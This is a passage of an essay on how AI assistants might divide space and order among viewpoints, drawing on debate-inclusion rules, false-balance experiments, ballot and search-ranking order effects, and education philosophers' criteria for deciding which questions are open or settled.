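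Perot's support roughly doubled between the start of the 1992 debates and election day, but he was also buying half-hour blocks of television time, so the whole increase can't be credited to the debates. Britain's first televised leaders' debate, in 2010, is a clearer case. Nick Clegg's Liberal Democrats rose from around 20% to around 30% in the polls within days. Three weeks later they won 23% of the vote, one point more than at the previous election. A debate can evidently lift a party over a 15% or 20% threshold very quickly, but the support may not last, and the circularity objection is weaker if it usually doesn't.

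Designers of AI assistants should worry about circularity at least as much as debate organizers should. A view that rarely appears in answers will win fewer supporters, and a later poll will then seem to justify leaving it out.

Replacing polls with another measure encourages candidates to game it. For their first debates of the 2020 campaign, the Democrats admitted candidates who had either 1% in three polls or 65,000 individual donors, a count meant to reward grassroots support. Candidates responded by asking for $1 donations, and John Delaney promised to give $2 to charity for each new donor. In the 2023 Republican race, which also counted donors, Doug Burgum mailed $20 gift cards to people who gave $1, and he qualified for the debate. By then the donor count was no longer a reliable measure of grassroots support. Polls are harder to buy, though a rich candidate can still raise his or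 her numbers with advertising.

Whatever a threshold measures, a tiny difference can decide whether a candidate is admitted. If each of the CPD's five polls had 1,000 respondents, a candidate with 750 supporters among the 5,000 would get 30 minutes of a three-way debate, and one with 749 would get none. Alternative tests reduce this problem, because a party that narrowly misses one can still pass another, but they don't remove it, as the Greens found.

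A second debate for lower-polling candidates gives unknown ones a chance to earn support that later polls can measure. In August 2015 Fox News put the top ten Republicans in its prime-time debate and the other seven in an earlier one. Carly Fiorina did so well in the early debate that she rose in the polls and was on CNN's main stage the next month, though the early debate had a much smaller audience and most of its participants gained little from it. In 2024 the BBC added a slot during the campaign as Reform UK rose in the polls. Election Analysis' *Is our television debate coverage finally starting to match up* argues that the decision was right because Reform won 14% of the vote, and that future schedules should leave room for such changes.

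Publishing the rules early makes them easier to game, because candidates know what to aim at, but it stops an organiser from choosing a threshold after seeing whom it would exclude. Arkansas's broadcaster could never have shown that it hadn't done this. An AI developer that sets a minimum level of support for including a view could publish that level, how it measures support and the date of the figures, so that outsiders could check whether the assistant follows the rule.

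## How do space and order change what readers believe?

An answer that gives two views the same number of words may lead readers to think they have similar support. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with news stories about vaccines and climate change. Their experiments grew out of a complaint about journalists, who were trained to report both sides and did so even on questions scientists had largely settled.

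### How common was false balance?

In the best-known count, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the sampled articles, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to global warming.

| How the article treated human influence | Share |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
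| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

About 94% of the articles mentioned both views. Boykoff and Boykoff thought the second group came closest to the science, so they objected to giving both views equal attention, not to mentioning both. An assistant can likewise report a fringe view without giving it half the answer.

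The brothers also classed 78% of articles as balanced on what to do about warming, according to ScienceBlog, and regarded this as bias too. The journalist John Fleck objected, in Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), that they had confused scientific findings with what people ought to do. Fleck was right because, as with New York's rent freeze, research alone couldn't settle the policy question, so reporters had good reason to cover several answers.

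The 53% figure is also old. In *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (2021), Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five English-speaking countries. About 90% represented human influence on the climate accurately, though several conservative papers did worse.

Counts for other subjects are harder to interpret. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) cites a study by Christopher Clarke in which 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles about a link between vaccines and autism were "balanced". But Clarke's category included articles that mentioned neither view, so these percentages can't be compared with the Boykoffs'. False balance still occurs. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, describes how some outlets presented the US president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller and scientists'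 rebuttals as equally valid.

### What the BBC changed

The geneticist Steve Jones assessed the BBC's science coverage for its governing body, the BBC Trust. The Trust published his report in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), along with a content analysis by Imperial College London. Jones praised most of the output. But he found that "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion", according to Chemistry World's *The BBC Trust's review of the corporation's science reporting*. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* reports that he called the BBC's climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance".

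The BBC said it would appoint a science editor and set up a forum for sharing information between programmes, and it later ran workshops on false balance for reporters. But Ponsford (2014), in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, reported Jones saying that the BBC was still making the same mistakes. In 2018 Ofcom ruled that the radio programme *Today* had broken its accuracy rules by leaving a former chancellor's claims about climate largely unchallenged. Later that year, seven years after Jones's finding, the BBC's head of news gave staff an instruction that producers could apply on the day: impartiality didn't require them to include outright deniers of climate change.

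### Does equal space mislead readers?

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. Three were about a link between vaccines and autism and gave claims for it, against it, or both, while the fourth was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes an almost identical experiment with 320 students, in which the balanced article also made readers less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Because of that similarity, the second result adds less evidence than a test with other materials would.

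The effect is moderate. When Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) planned the experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, they used a *d* of 0.34, based on earlier research on false balance. This means that the average scores of people who had and hadn't read a balanced article would differ by 0.34 standard deviations. About 63% of those who hadn't read it would score above the average of those who had.

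Readers in these experiments responded reasonably, since someone who knows little about vaccines and reads an article with claims on both sides has some reason to conclude that experts disagree. A harder test is whether balanced coverage still misleads people who know exactly what share of experts takes each side.

Koehler (2016) tested that in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using statements that had been judged by a University of Chicago panel of economists, the forerunner of the Kent Clark Center's panel. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Each of 393 Americans saw one statement with the panel's percentages. Some also saw a short comment from an economist on each side, so the 2% who disagreed about the carbon tax supplied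 half the comments on it.

People who saw the comments thought the economists agreed less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. This happened almost entirely on the two statements with a strong consensus. Those who saw the comments were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The distortion was clearest when Koehler asked for a general rating of agreement. It was weaker when he asked how likely two randomly chosen experts were to agree, and wasn't statistically significant when he asked people to predict the views of 20 more economists.

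Koehler found the same pattern with film reviews. In three experiments, people estimated films' overall scores from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, with *d* between 0.29 and 0.59. The effect was largest when Koehler had people rate each excerpt to make them pay attention to it. Those people estimated the acclaimed films' scores at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 89 for people who saw only the counts.

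Koehler suggests several reasons. People may overlook that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissented. Seeing two sides may also lead them to start from an even split, as Bogard and colleagues saw when people divided wealth among groups. Or disagreement itself may make people unsure. He proposes showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view, which might correct the error. For the carbon tax, that would take about 46 supportive comments for each critical one, too many for a short answer.

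### More voices, a warning or a plain statement?

Schmid and colleagues tested a cruder version of proportional weight. In three experiments, 887 students in Germany watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. An advocate either answered the denier's claims or stayed silent. In the last two experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance that didn't say whether the discussion was an example of it.

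Watching the discussion lowered students' intention to get vaccinated in all three experiments. The size of the change varied between students, and the table shows what share of that variation each remedy explains, leaving out the variation explained by the other remedies.

| Remedy | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five advocates to one denier | under 0.1% | 0.6% (could be chance) |
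| Warning about false balance | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Rebuttal by an advocate | 7.8% | 12.9% |

Outnumbering the deniers had no detectable benefit, but this doesn't show that proportional airtime fails, because the extra advocates got no extra time. In the first two experiments, one person spoke for each side regardless of how many guests it had, and in the third, the speakers divided the same set of arguments among themselves. Viewers seem to have paid little attention to the number of guests. The rebuttal, which did give advocates more to say, helped most.

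A weight-of-evidence statement describes how experts or evidence divide between the views presented. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. This happened whether the claims appeared alone or beside the consensus view, and regardless of who made them. The drop disappeared among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp said in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022).

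This finding and Koehler's can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler found that adding comments worsened the judgements of readers who all had the exact percentages, while Imundo and Rapp found that adding a statement improved the judgements of readers who had seen contrarian claims. If so, an answer with opposing arguments and a clear statement would inform readers better than the arguments alone, but leave them with a somewhat weaker sense of the consensus than the statement alone.

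Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, told some of their 206 American participants, in one sentence, that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Those participants estimated agreement at 90% on average, compared with 84% in the control group, so many of them may just have repeated the number. They also believed less strongly that vaccines cause autism, by roughly half a standard deviation, though the control group had only 43 people.

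Larger studies suggest that such statements change what people think experts believe much more than what they believe themselves. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested a message about the climate consensus on 10,527 people in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024). The message improved perceptions of the consensus by a *d* of 0.47, but it shifted beliefs about climate change by only about 0.06 to 0.10 and didn't directly increase support for public action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* lists earlier studies in which consensus messages had no effect on beliefs or policy support, or backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans.

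These results are disappointing for a campaigner, but they matter less for an assistant trying to describe expert opinion, because it has done its job once the reader knows what experts think.

The statement also has to count independent sources, not reports. In four experiments, Yousif and Aboody (2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when every report of it came from one original source as when the sources were independent. This was true even when participants had just said that independent sources deserve more belief. An assistant that writes "many articles report" could therefore make a view that rests on a single study seem better supported than it is.

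### First on the ballot

An answer also puts views in an order, and the best evidence on what order does comes from ballots. Ohio rotates candidates' names from precinct to precinct, so each candidate comes first for some voters. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick used this rotation to study 118 races in three Ohio counties in 1992. They found that order affected the vote in 48% of the races, nearly always favouring the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was larger when the ballot didn't show parties or the race had received little publicity.

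California lists candidates on its ballots in the order of a randomly drawn alphabet, then rotates the names of statewide candidates by district. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used this lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002. They found that in general elections, being listed first helped minor-party and nonpartisan candidates but had no detectable benefit for major-party candidates. In primaries, where party labels can't help voters choose, it helped everyone: major-party candidates gained one to three percentage points, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote.

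In both studies, order mattered most to people who had little other information. Users of an assistant often have little too, because they tend to ask about things they don't know. But undecided voters still have to mark the ballot, and picking the first name is an easy way to do it. A reader who has just seen arguments for two positions doesn't have to choose between them.

Koehler's economics experiment tested the effect of order within a short text. The order of the supporting and opposing comments did not affect how much agreement people saw among the experts. It did affect whether people thought there was enough agreement to guide policy, with an average rating of 3.25 out of 5 when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the opposing comment did. Placing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference. Since only one of his measures showed an order effect, this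 is only weak evidence that order matters.

### First on the results page

Experiments on search engines have produced much larger figures. In five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine whose top results favoured one candidate. They concluded in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015) that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that many people didn't notice the bias.

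Epstein and Robertson's percentages measure the increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate, so a rise from 50 people in 100 to 60 counts as 20%. In most of their experiments, Americans chose between two candidates in a past Australian election. They knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no other source of information. The Indian experiment, which used real voters during a real campaign, found a shift of about 10%. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig argued in a 2017 critique that the headline figures exaggerate what a biased ranking could do to an election. That seems fair, because friends, party loyalties and television also influence real voters. The experiments still show that high-ranked results influence people more than their content warrants.

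*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), a follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, is more useful for anyone designing answers because it tested ways to reduce the effect. The biased ranking shifted preferences by 39%. A warning that the results were biased cut this to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates, an arrangement the researchers compared to an equal-time rule.

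Alternating between viewpoints is easy with 30 search results but hard with two paragraphs, because one must come first. An assistant could instead randomize the order for each user, much as California uses a lottery. Each reader would still see one view first, but no view would have an advantage across all readers. The Swiss booklet's summary, by contrast, always puts the government's view first.

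### When leaving a view out backfires

The evidence is mixed for omitting dissenting claims, which would be the simplest remedy if they make people underestimate a consensus. In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues tested messages promoting the measles vaccine on American parents. Correcting the claim that the vaccine causes autism reduced belief in that claim, but it also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents most hostile to vaccines. Later studies have often failed to find this backfire effect, and van der Linden told Scientific American that researchers had perhaps been "overselling" it. It would therefore be a mistake to design an assistant around the fear that corrections do harm.

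Research on how a text treats the opposing side has produced a more durable finding. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues gave American soldiers messages about how long the war with Japan would last. Soldiers who already agreed found a one-sided message more convincing, but those who disagreed were more persuaded by one that acknowledged their view. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages tend to be more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answer the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they only mention them. Schmid and colleagues' rebuttals fit this pattern. A list of what "supporters argue" and "critics say" mentions opposing arguments without answering them.

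*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 believers in homeopathy, who read that some individual studies support it but that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, people who read only about the consensus were the most likely to give up their belief, and most versions that also mentioned the favourable studies did significantly worse. O'Keefe's result would predict this, because those versions didn't explain why the individual studies might be wrong.

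Leaving out those studies can affect more than persuasion, because a believer who already knows about them may decide that the assistant is hiding them. The studies don't need half the answer, but a sentence that mentions them and explains why they don't change the overall result would be more honest than omitting them.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments. Error ranges and probabilities mostly helped or did no harm, while portraying experts as in conflict was more likely to have negative effects. So an assistant can say how uncertain an estimate is without presenting the uncertainty as a dispute between two experts.

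Another danger is leaving out a view that turns out to be right. On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching the coronavirus. Five weeks later, the federal health agency was recommending cloth face coverings for everyone. An assistant that left out dissenters in March would have been giving the wrong advice by April. Rapp later used masks as another example of false balance, arguing that physicians broadly agree they help. But a 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials left it uncertain whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses. The evidence for wearing masks also includes laboratory and observational studies, but it is much less one-sided than the evidence for human-caused warming.

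A weight-of-evidence statement is therefore safer if it specifies whose views it counts and when they were recorded. Unlike "experts agree", the statement "In a 2023 survey, most specialists thought so" remains true even if specialists later change their minds.

### From news articles to chatbot answers

Most of these experiments used one news article, one broadcast or one page of search results, and measured opinions minutes later. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, as they can with an AI assistant. A few studies have looked at assistants directly, but they mostly examine how persuasive or credible a reply is and don't compare ways of dividing its space among viewpoints.

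Length itself seems to affect what readers believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra words didn't make the answers more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with chatbots meant to persuade them. Chatbots that made more checkable claims changed more minds, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

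If these results carry over to answers with two sides, equal word counts wouldn't be enough to give both sides equal influence. A hundred words with five statistics would probably sway more readers than a hundred words of general principle. Equal space also favours familiar views, as Boykoff and Boykoff noted, because new ideas take longer to explain.

Spoken assistants may increase the influence of whatever comes first, because they often give only one answer. In *The Answer Bot Effect* (2022), Epstein and three colleagues used a simulated voice assistant and the same Australian election. A single biased answer shifted preferences by more than 40% on the same relative measure, again among people who knew little about the candidates.

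Conversation can also change the effect of order. In the homeopathy experiments, readers who saw the favourable studies first were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say at the end that homeopathy doesn't work, but only if the researchers asked them halfway through how far they trusted the research. Having just said that they trusted it, they may have found it awkward to dismiss its overall conclusion. Without that question, order made no reliable difference. People reading an article aren't asked for their views partway through, but users often respond to an assistant's first reply before seeing the second.

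Repetition may matter more than any of this. After judging ten films, Koehler's participants rated how much critics generally agreed. Those who had read the best and worst review of every film saw about one standard deviation less agreement than those who had seen only the counts, a gap far larger than the effect on any film's score. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the first group had read ten pairs of clashing reviews. But it suggests that someone who asks an assistant about a different scientific question each day, and always gets one expert on each side, could come to underestimate how much experts generally agree.

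The experiments on false balance also leave out the comparison a developer most needs, between an answer that gives dissenters half the words and one that gives them a fifth, with the same arguments in both. They test whether a dissenting view appears, who voices it and what appears beside it. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence for stating how experts divide will remain considerably better than the evidence for any particular share of the space.

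## Which questions should be treated as open, and which as settled?

Equal space misleads readers most when the evidence has already answered the question, so an assistant has to decide whether a question is open before dividing its answer among viewpoints. Teachers make the same decision when pupils ask about a controversial question. They can try to persuade pupils of one answer or explain the rival answers without favouring any. Philosophers of education call these approaches directive and non-directive teaching, and have proposed behavioural, epistemic and political criteria for choosing between them.

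Pupils have to stay in class and sit the exam, whereas most users of an assistant are adults who can stop reading. This difference weakens the case for an assistant to persuade anyone, but not the case against telling people that a settled question is open.

### Do people disagree?

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people in fact disagree about it. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, quotes the philosopher Robert Dearden's version, which requires that "numbers of people" disagree. A pollster can apply this test without anyone having to judge whose views are unreasonable, which is an advantage for an institution that serves people with different views.

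The philosopher Michael Hand rejects the criterion because it would count too many questions as open. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide to one of Hand's articles on the subject, gives the example of people who deny that the world is round, a view on which no geography teacher should stay neutral.

Requiring a minimum level of disagreement before treating a question as open would rule out flat-earthers, who are few, but some false beliefs are popular. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. A 40% threshold would keep that belief out of biology lessons, but it would also exclude every policy with 39% support from lessons on politics.

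Disagreement is still a good guide to whether a false view needs mentioning. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, argues that teachers should raise discredited claims only when pupils believe them or might come to. Asking a class whether the Holocaust happened, when every pupil knows it did, creates doubt. Similarly, a parent who asks an assistant when a baby's next vaccination is due doesn't need a paragraph on the false claim that vaccines cause autism, but one who asks whether the vaccine is safe may well have heard that claim.

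### Could both sides be reasonable?

Under the epistemic criterion, a question is open only if people can hold opposing answers to it without going against reason. Dearden proposed the criterion in 1981. Hand developed it in 2008 and defended it in *Revisited* (2025).

Tillson finds two arguments in Hand's work for teaching questions as settled when the evidence is decisive and as open when it isn't. If a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, pupils will conclude that evidence can't settle anything. If the evidence isn't decisive, a teacher can get pupils to believe one answer only by means other than giving reasons, which is indoctrination.

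Tillson thinks both arguments fail. The philosophers Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith had already answered the first by pointing out that pupils given a maths problem without its solution don't decide that it has none. They realise the teacher wants them to find it. As for indoctrination, several answers to a question can each be supported by good reasons, and a teacher could persuade pupils of one by giving the reasons for it.

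The first argument is stronger for assistants than for teachers. Someone who asks a direct question and gets arguments for both sides has no reason to think this is an exercise, and experiments on false balance suggest that many readers will conclude that experts are divided.

Instead of using Hand's arguments, Tillson argues that the more harm a false belief can do, the stronger the duty to teach the truth plainly. If only doctors knew that smoking caused cancer, and one of them told a dying smoker, "you never asked", most people would think the doctor had been wrong to keep quiet. But Tillson admits that nobody can say how much harm a mistake does without first deciding which belief is the mistake. Two people who disagree about whether a supplement works will also disagree about whether the question matters.

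Someone also has to judge what counts as reasonable. Tillson would defer to agreement among the relevant experts, because teachers and pupils can't assess most of the evidence. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, that shows the topic is beyond the class. The same applies if a user persuades an assistant to reject relativity over twenty messages.

Deference is harder to defend when people disagree about the standards themselves. *What is a controversial issue?* examines how Hand applies the criterion to moral arguments that rest on scriptural authority. A believer who regards scripture as good evidence won't accept a secular philosopher's ruling that such arguments are unreasonable.

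In Tillson's later version of the criterion, teachers should encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports, so there are many grades between open and settled. In one of his examples, it is certain that dinosaurs existed, while the claim that an asteroid killed them is well supported but less secure. A teacher who presented both with the same confidence would mislead the class. An assistant can follow this version more easily than the two-way one, since it only has to choose between words such as "certainly", "probably" and "possibly".

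### Public values and live politics

Under the political criterion, a moral question is open if a society's public values, such as basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn an answer. The argument for it is that everyone pays for state schools, so the state shouldn't use them to promote ideals that free and equal citizens may reject.

Hand objects that this confuses teaching with force. The state shouldn't make people eat vegetables, but a school can still teach that vegetables are good for them. The reply must be that persuasion by a powerful institution is also a kind of pressure. That has some merit for schools, which children can't leave, and perhaps for assistants if a few companies end up answering most people's questions, but it doesn't justify declining to say that vegetables are healthy.

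Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied politics teaching in American high schools, prefer a different political test. Under their "politically authentic" criterion, issues are open when they "have traction in the public sphere, appearing on ballots, in courts", in party platforms and in legislatures (Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*). They want pupils to be able to take part in the arguments their country is having. If a state is about to vote on defining marriage, they say, a teacher who announces the right answer hasn't prepared pupils for that debate.

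Tillson replies that a teacher can aim at the right answer without announcing it, by running a good discussion. Hess and McAvoy criticise a similar approach. Jordan (2021), in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, recounts their example of Joel Kushner, a teacher who asked a class whether the United States should torture terrorism suspects and later realised that his choice of reading had steered pupils towards No. They thought this was wrong because he had presented the question as open. An assistant does the same if it offers two columns and fills one with feeble arguments. If a developer thinks a question is settled, the assistant would be more honest to give the answer and the reasons for it.

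A determined party can make any falsehood pass the authenticity test. Jordan notes that climate change stays politically open as long as enough voters dispute it to carry an election, whatever the evidence. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess proposes splitting the question, as John Fleck did when criticising the Boykoffs. The human cause of climate change is settled, but the response to it is open.

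Hess and McAvoy also describe issues as "in the tip" when they are moving between open and settled. Whether women should vote went from open to settled in the United States. Abortion moved the other way, at least in law. *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education*, a 2004 article by Hess, reports that virtually all of one group of teachers said they avoided *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that made abortion a constitutional right, although they knew the issue was still controversial. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022, and voters in more than a dozen states have since decided ballot measures on abortion. The moral question was open throughout, so an assistant that took the law as proof that it was settled would have been wrong both before and after 2022.

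### Vaccines, marriage and slavery

The criteria give different results for the same questions. The table applies them to the United States today.

| Criterion | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should same-sex couples be able to marry? | Was slavery wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open | Open | Settled, apart from a tiny fringe |
| Epistemic | Settled: no | Settled if Hand is right about the arguments | Settled: yes |
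| Political (public values) | No answer | Settled: yes, on most readings of equal rights | Settled: yes |
| Politically authentic | Open | Close to settled | Settled: yes |

Only the epistemic criterion gives the right result on vaccines. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the measles vaccine. Basic rights have no bearing on that finding, and political campaigns against vaccines don't weaken it.

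Same-sex marriage is harder to classify. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 68% of Americans supported it. On the related question of whether gay sex is wrong, Hand considered three arguments that it is and concluded that none is rationally defensible. If he is right, there is only one reasonable view and the question is settled. Aldridge suggests that readers who disagree could look for a defensible argument in the work of the philosopher John Finnis. Anyone who found one would have to call the question open. Developers who apply the epistemic criterion to moral questions therefore have to judge the arguments, and people who reject their judgement will also reject the label.

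Same-sex marriage is also a separate question from the one Hand discussed, because someone can disapprove of gay sex and still think the state should treat couples equally. An assistant can at least be definite about the law. Same-sex couples have been able to marry throughout the United States since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, and in November 2025 the Court declined to hear a request to overturn it.

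Slavery is an easy case now but was a difficult one in 1850. American parties, courts and voters were fighting over it, so the behavioural and authenticity tests would have classed it as open. The public values of the time would not have settled it against slavery either, because the Constitution protected slaveholders. The epistemic criterion could have given the right answer, but only if whoever applied it had listened to enslaved people. Tillson cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that legislators found it easier to uphold slavery because they never learned of its indignities.

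That history bears on a proposal by Johannes Drerup, a German philosopher of education, to combine the political and epistemic criteria. Human rights and scientific standards would together limit what teachers present as open. Bärmann, Behnke and Thein, in *Controversy in the Philosophy-Classroom*, worry that this would reproduce mainstream opinion and shut out marginal or utopian views. The immediate abolition of slavery, for example, was a marginal view in 1850. Dropping the limits altogether isn't attractive either, because teachers could then present the shape of the earth as an open question. A better precaution is for an assistant to give its reasons whenever it calls something settled, so that a reader with a good objection knows which reason to challenge.

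An assistant can treat the wrongness of slavery as settled while leaving open how prisons may use inmates' labour. In 2024 Californians voted on whether to ban forced labour as a punishment for crime, and about 53% voted No.

### Taking the minimum wage apart

Most political questions have both empirical parts and parts about policy and value. When Hess began teaching in 1979, her colleagues trained her to separate the two before a discussion started. For example, "Should the United States raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour?" has at least three parts.

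| Part | Kind of question | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum now? | Fact about the law | State it: $7.25 federally since 2009, with higher minimums in about 30 states |
| How many jobs would a rise cost? | Empirical, with experts divided | Give estimates and say how experts divide |
| How many lost jobs would the extra pay be worth? | Value | Give the main reasons on each side |

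In 2015, the University of Chicago asked its panel of economists whether gradually raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2020 would substantially lower employment among low-wage workers. 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain. An answer that said either "economists warn of job losses" or "economists find no harm" would leave out most of the panel.

The survey is also a decade old. Because of inflation, $15 now buys roughly what $11 did in 2015, so a rise to $15 would be a much smaller change than the one the panel was asked to judge.

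As with New York's rent freeze, people who agree about the effects can still disagree about the policy. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage by 2025 would raise pay for about 17 million workers, lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. That is about 12 pay rises for each job lost. Some people will think this clearly justifies the policy. Others will answer that losing a job hurts far more than a pay rise helps, and that the workers who lose their jobs never agreed to it.

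People can easily pass off answers to the third part as expertise. In 2013 the Chicago panel considered a smaller rise, to $9. On whether it would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed. But 47% agreed, and only 11% disagreed, that the costs were small enough compared with the benefits to make the rise desirable. The second result partly reflects what economists know about the size of the costs. It also reflects how much they care about low-paid workers' incomes compared with other things, and economists have no more authority on that than anyone else.

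### Who gets to call it a fact?

Dividing a question like this isn't neutral either. The table lists jobs as the empirical issue, which suits opponents of a rise because that is where any harm would show up. A supporter might have chosen poverty or staff turnover instead. A fair division needs at least one effect that each side considers important.

People also tend to call a claim factual when they like it. In a 2018 survey, Pew Research Center asked Americans to sort statements into facts and opinions. Pew classed the statement that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" as an opinion, but 37% of Democrats called it factual, compared with 17% of Republicans.

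Labelling a dispute factual or moral determines who gets to answer it. If the abortion dispute is about when a human organism begins to exist, biologists can answer it, and many opponents of abortion are happy with what they say. If it is about when a human life acquires rights, or what a woman owes a fetus, biology can't settle it. Calling the dispute purely factual therefore favours opponents of abortion. Supporters of abortion rights benefit when it is called a private moral matter, because that label leaves out the opponents' belief that someone else's life is at stake.

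The label can also protect a falsehood. A politician who is asked whether vaccines cause autism may reply that parents should decide, which changes a factual question into one about parents' rights. An assistant can answer both questions, as long as it doesn't treat an answer to the second as an answer to the first.

Asking what would change people's minds can help show what they disagree about. If most supporters of the death penalty would still support it after learning that it deters nobody, because they think murderers deserve it, then an answer made up of deterrence statistics doesn't address their disagreement with opponents.

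In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 75% leaned towards thinking capital punishment impermissible and 18% towards thinking it permissible. That majority carries less weight than a scientific consensus, such as economists might one day reach about the effect on jobs. Tillson compares expert agreement to several people working out a long sum and getting the same total, which is reassuring because each of them could have caught the others' mistakes. But philosophers can't check a moral verdict by experiment or prediction. Their judgements may not be much steadier than other people's either. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected everyone else's.

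Philosophers are better than most people at showing that an argument contradicts itself or would justify something its author finds appalling. An assistant can use their work to drop bad arguments from both sides, but not to decide which side is right.

### When the experts are wrong or officials change their minds

Every criterion that relies on expert agreement will sometimes exclude a view that experts later accept. Tillson points out that Darwin may have known that evolution happened by natural selection while other biologists were still divided. But other people had no good way to tell his theory from a clever mistake, so Tillson wants experts to agree before teachers treat a theory as settled.

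Stomach ulcers are a more recent case. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed acid and stress. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, suspected a bacterium, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it to support their explanation. In 1994, an American government panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005. An assistant in 1985 couldn't have known that they were right, but it could have said that most specialists blamed acid and that two researchers had early evidence for a bacterial cause, which others hadn't yet tested properly. That one sentence would have served patients better than silence or equal space for both views.

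How thoroughly a view has been tested matters more than how few people hold it. Few people had tested Marshall and Warren's idea in 1985, whereas researchers have looked for a link between vaccines and autism for more than two decades without finding one. People also forget the outsiders who were wrong, who far outnumber those who were right.

Official bodies can change their positions without major new evidence, so an assistant should also check the research itself. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. No major new study had appeared. The following month a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research and again found no causal link. An assistant that relied on the CDC alone would have started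 treating a settled question as open.

Such bodies also make ordinary mistakes. Jordan cites a report that the CDC based its school mask advice on a flawed study. It is safer to compare several institutions in different countries, and to ask what new evidence supports any sudden change.

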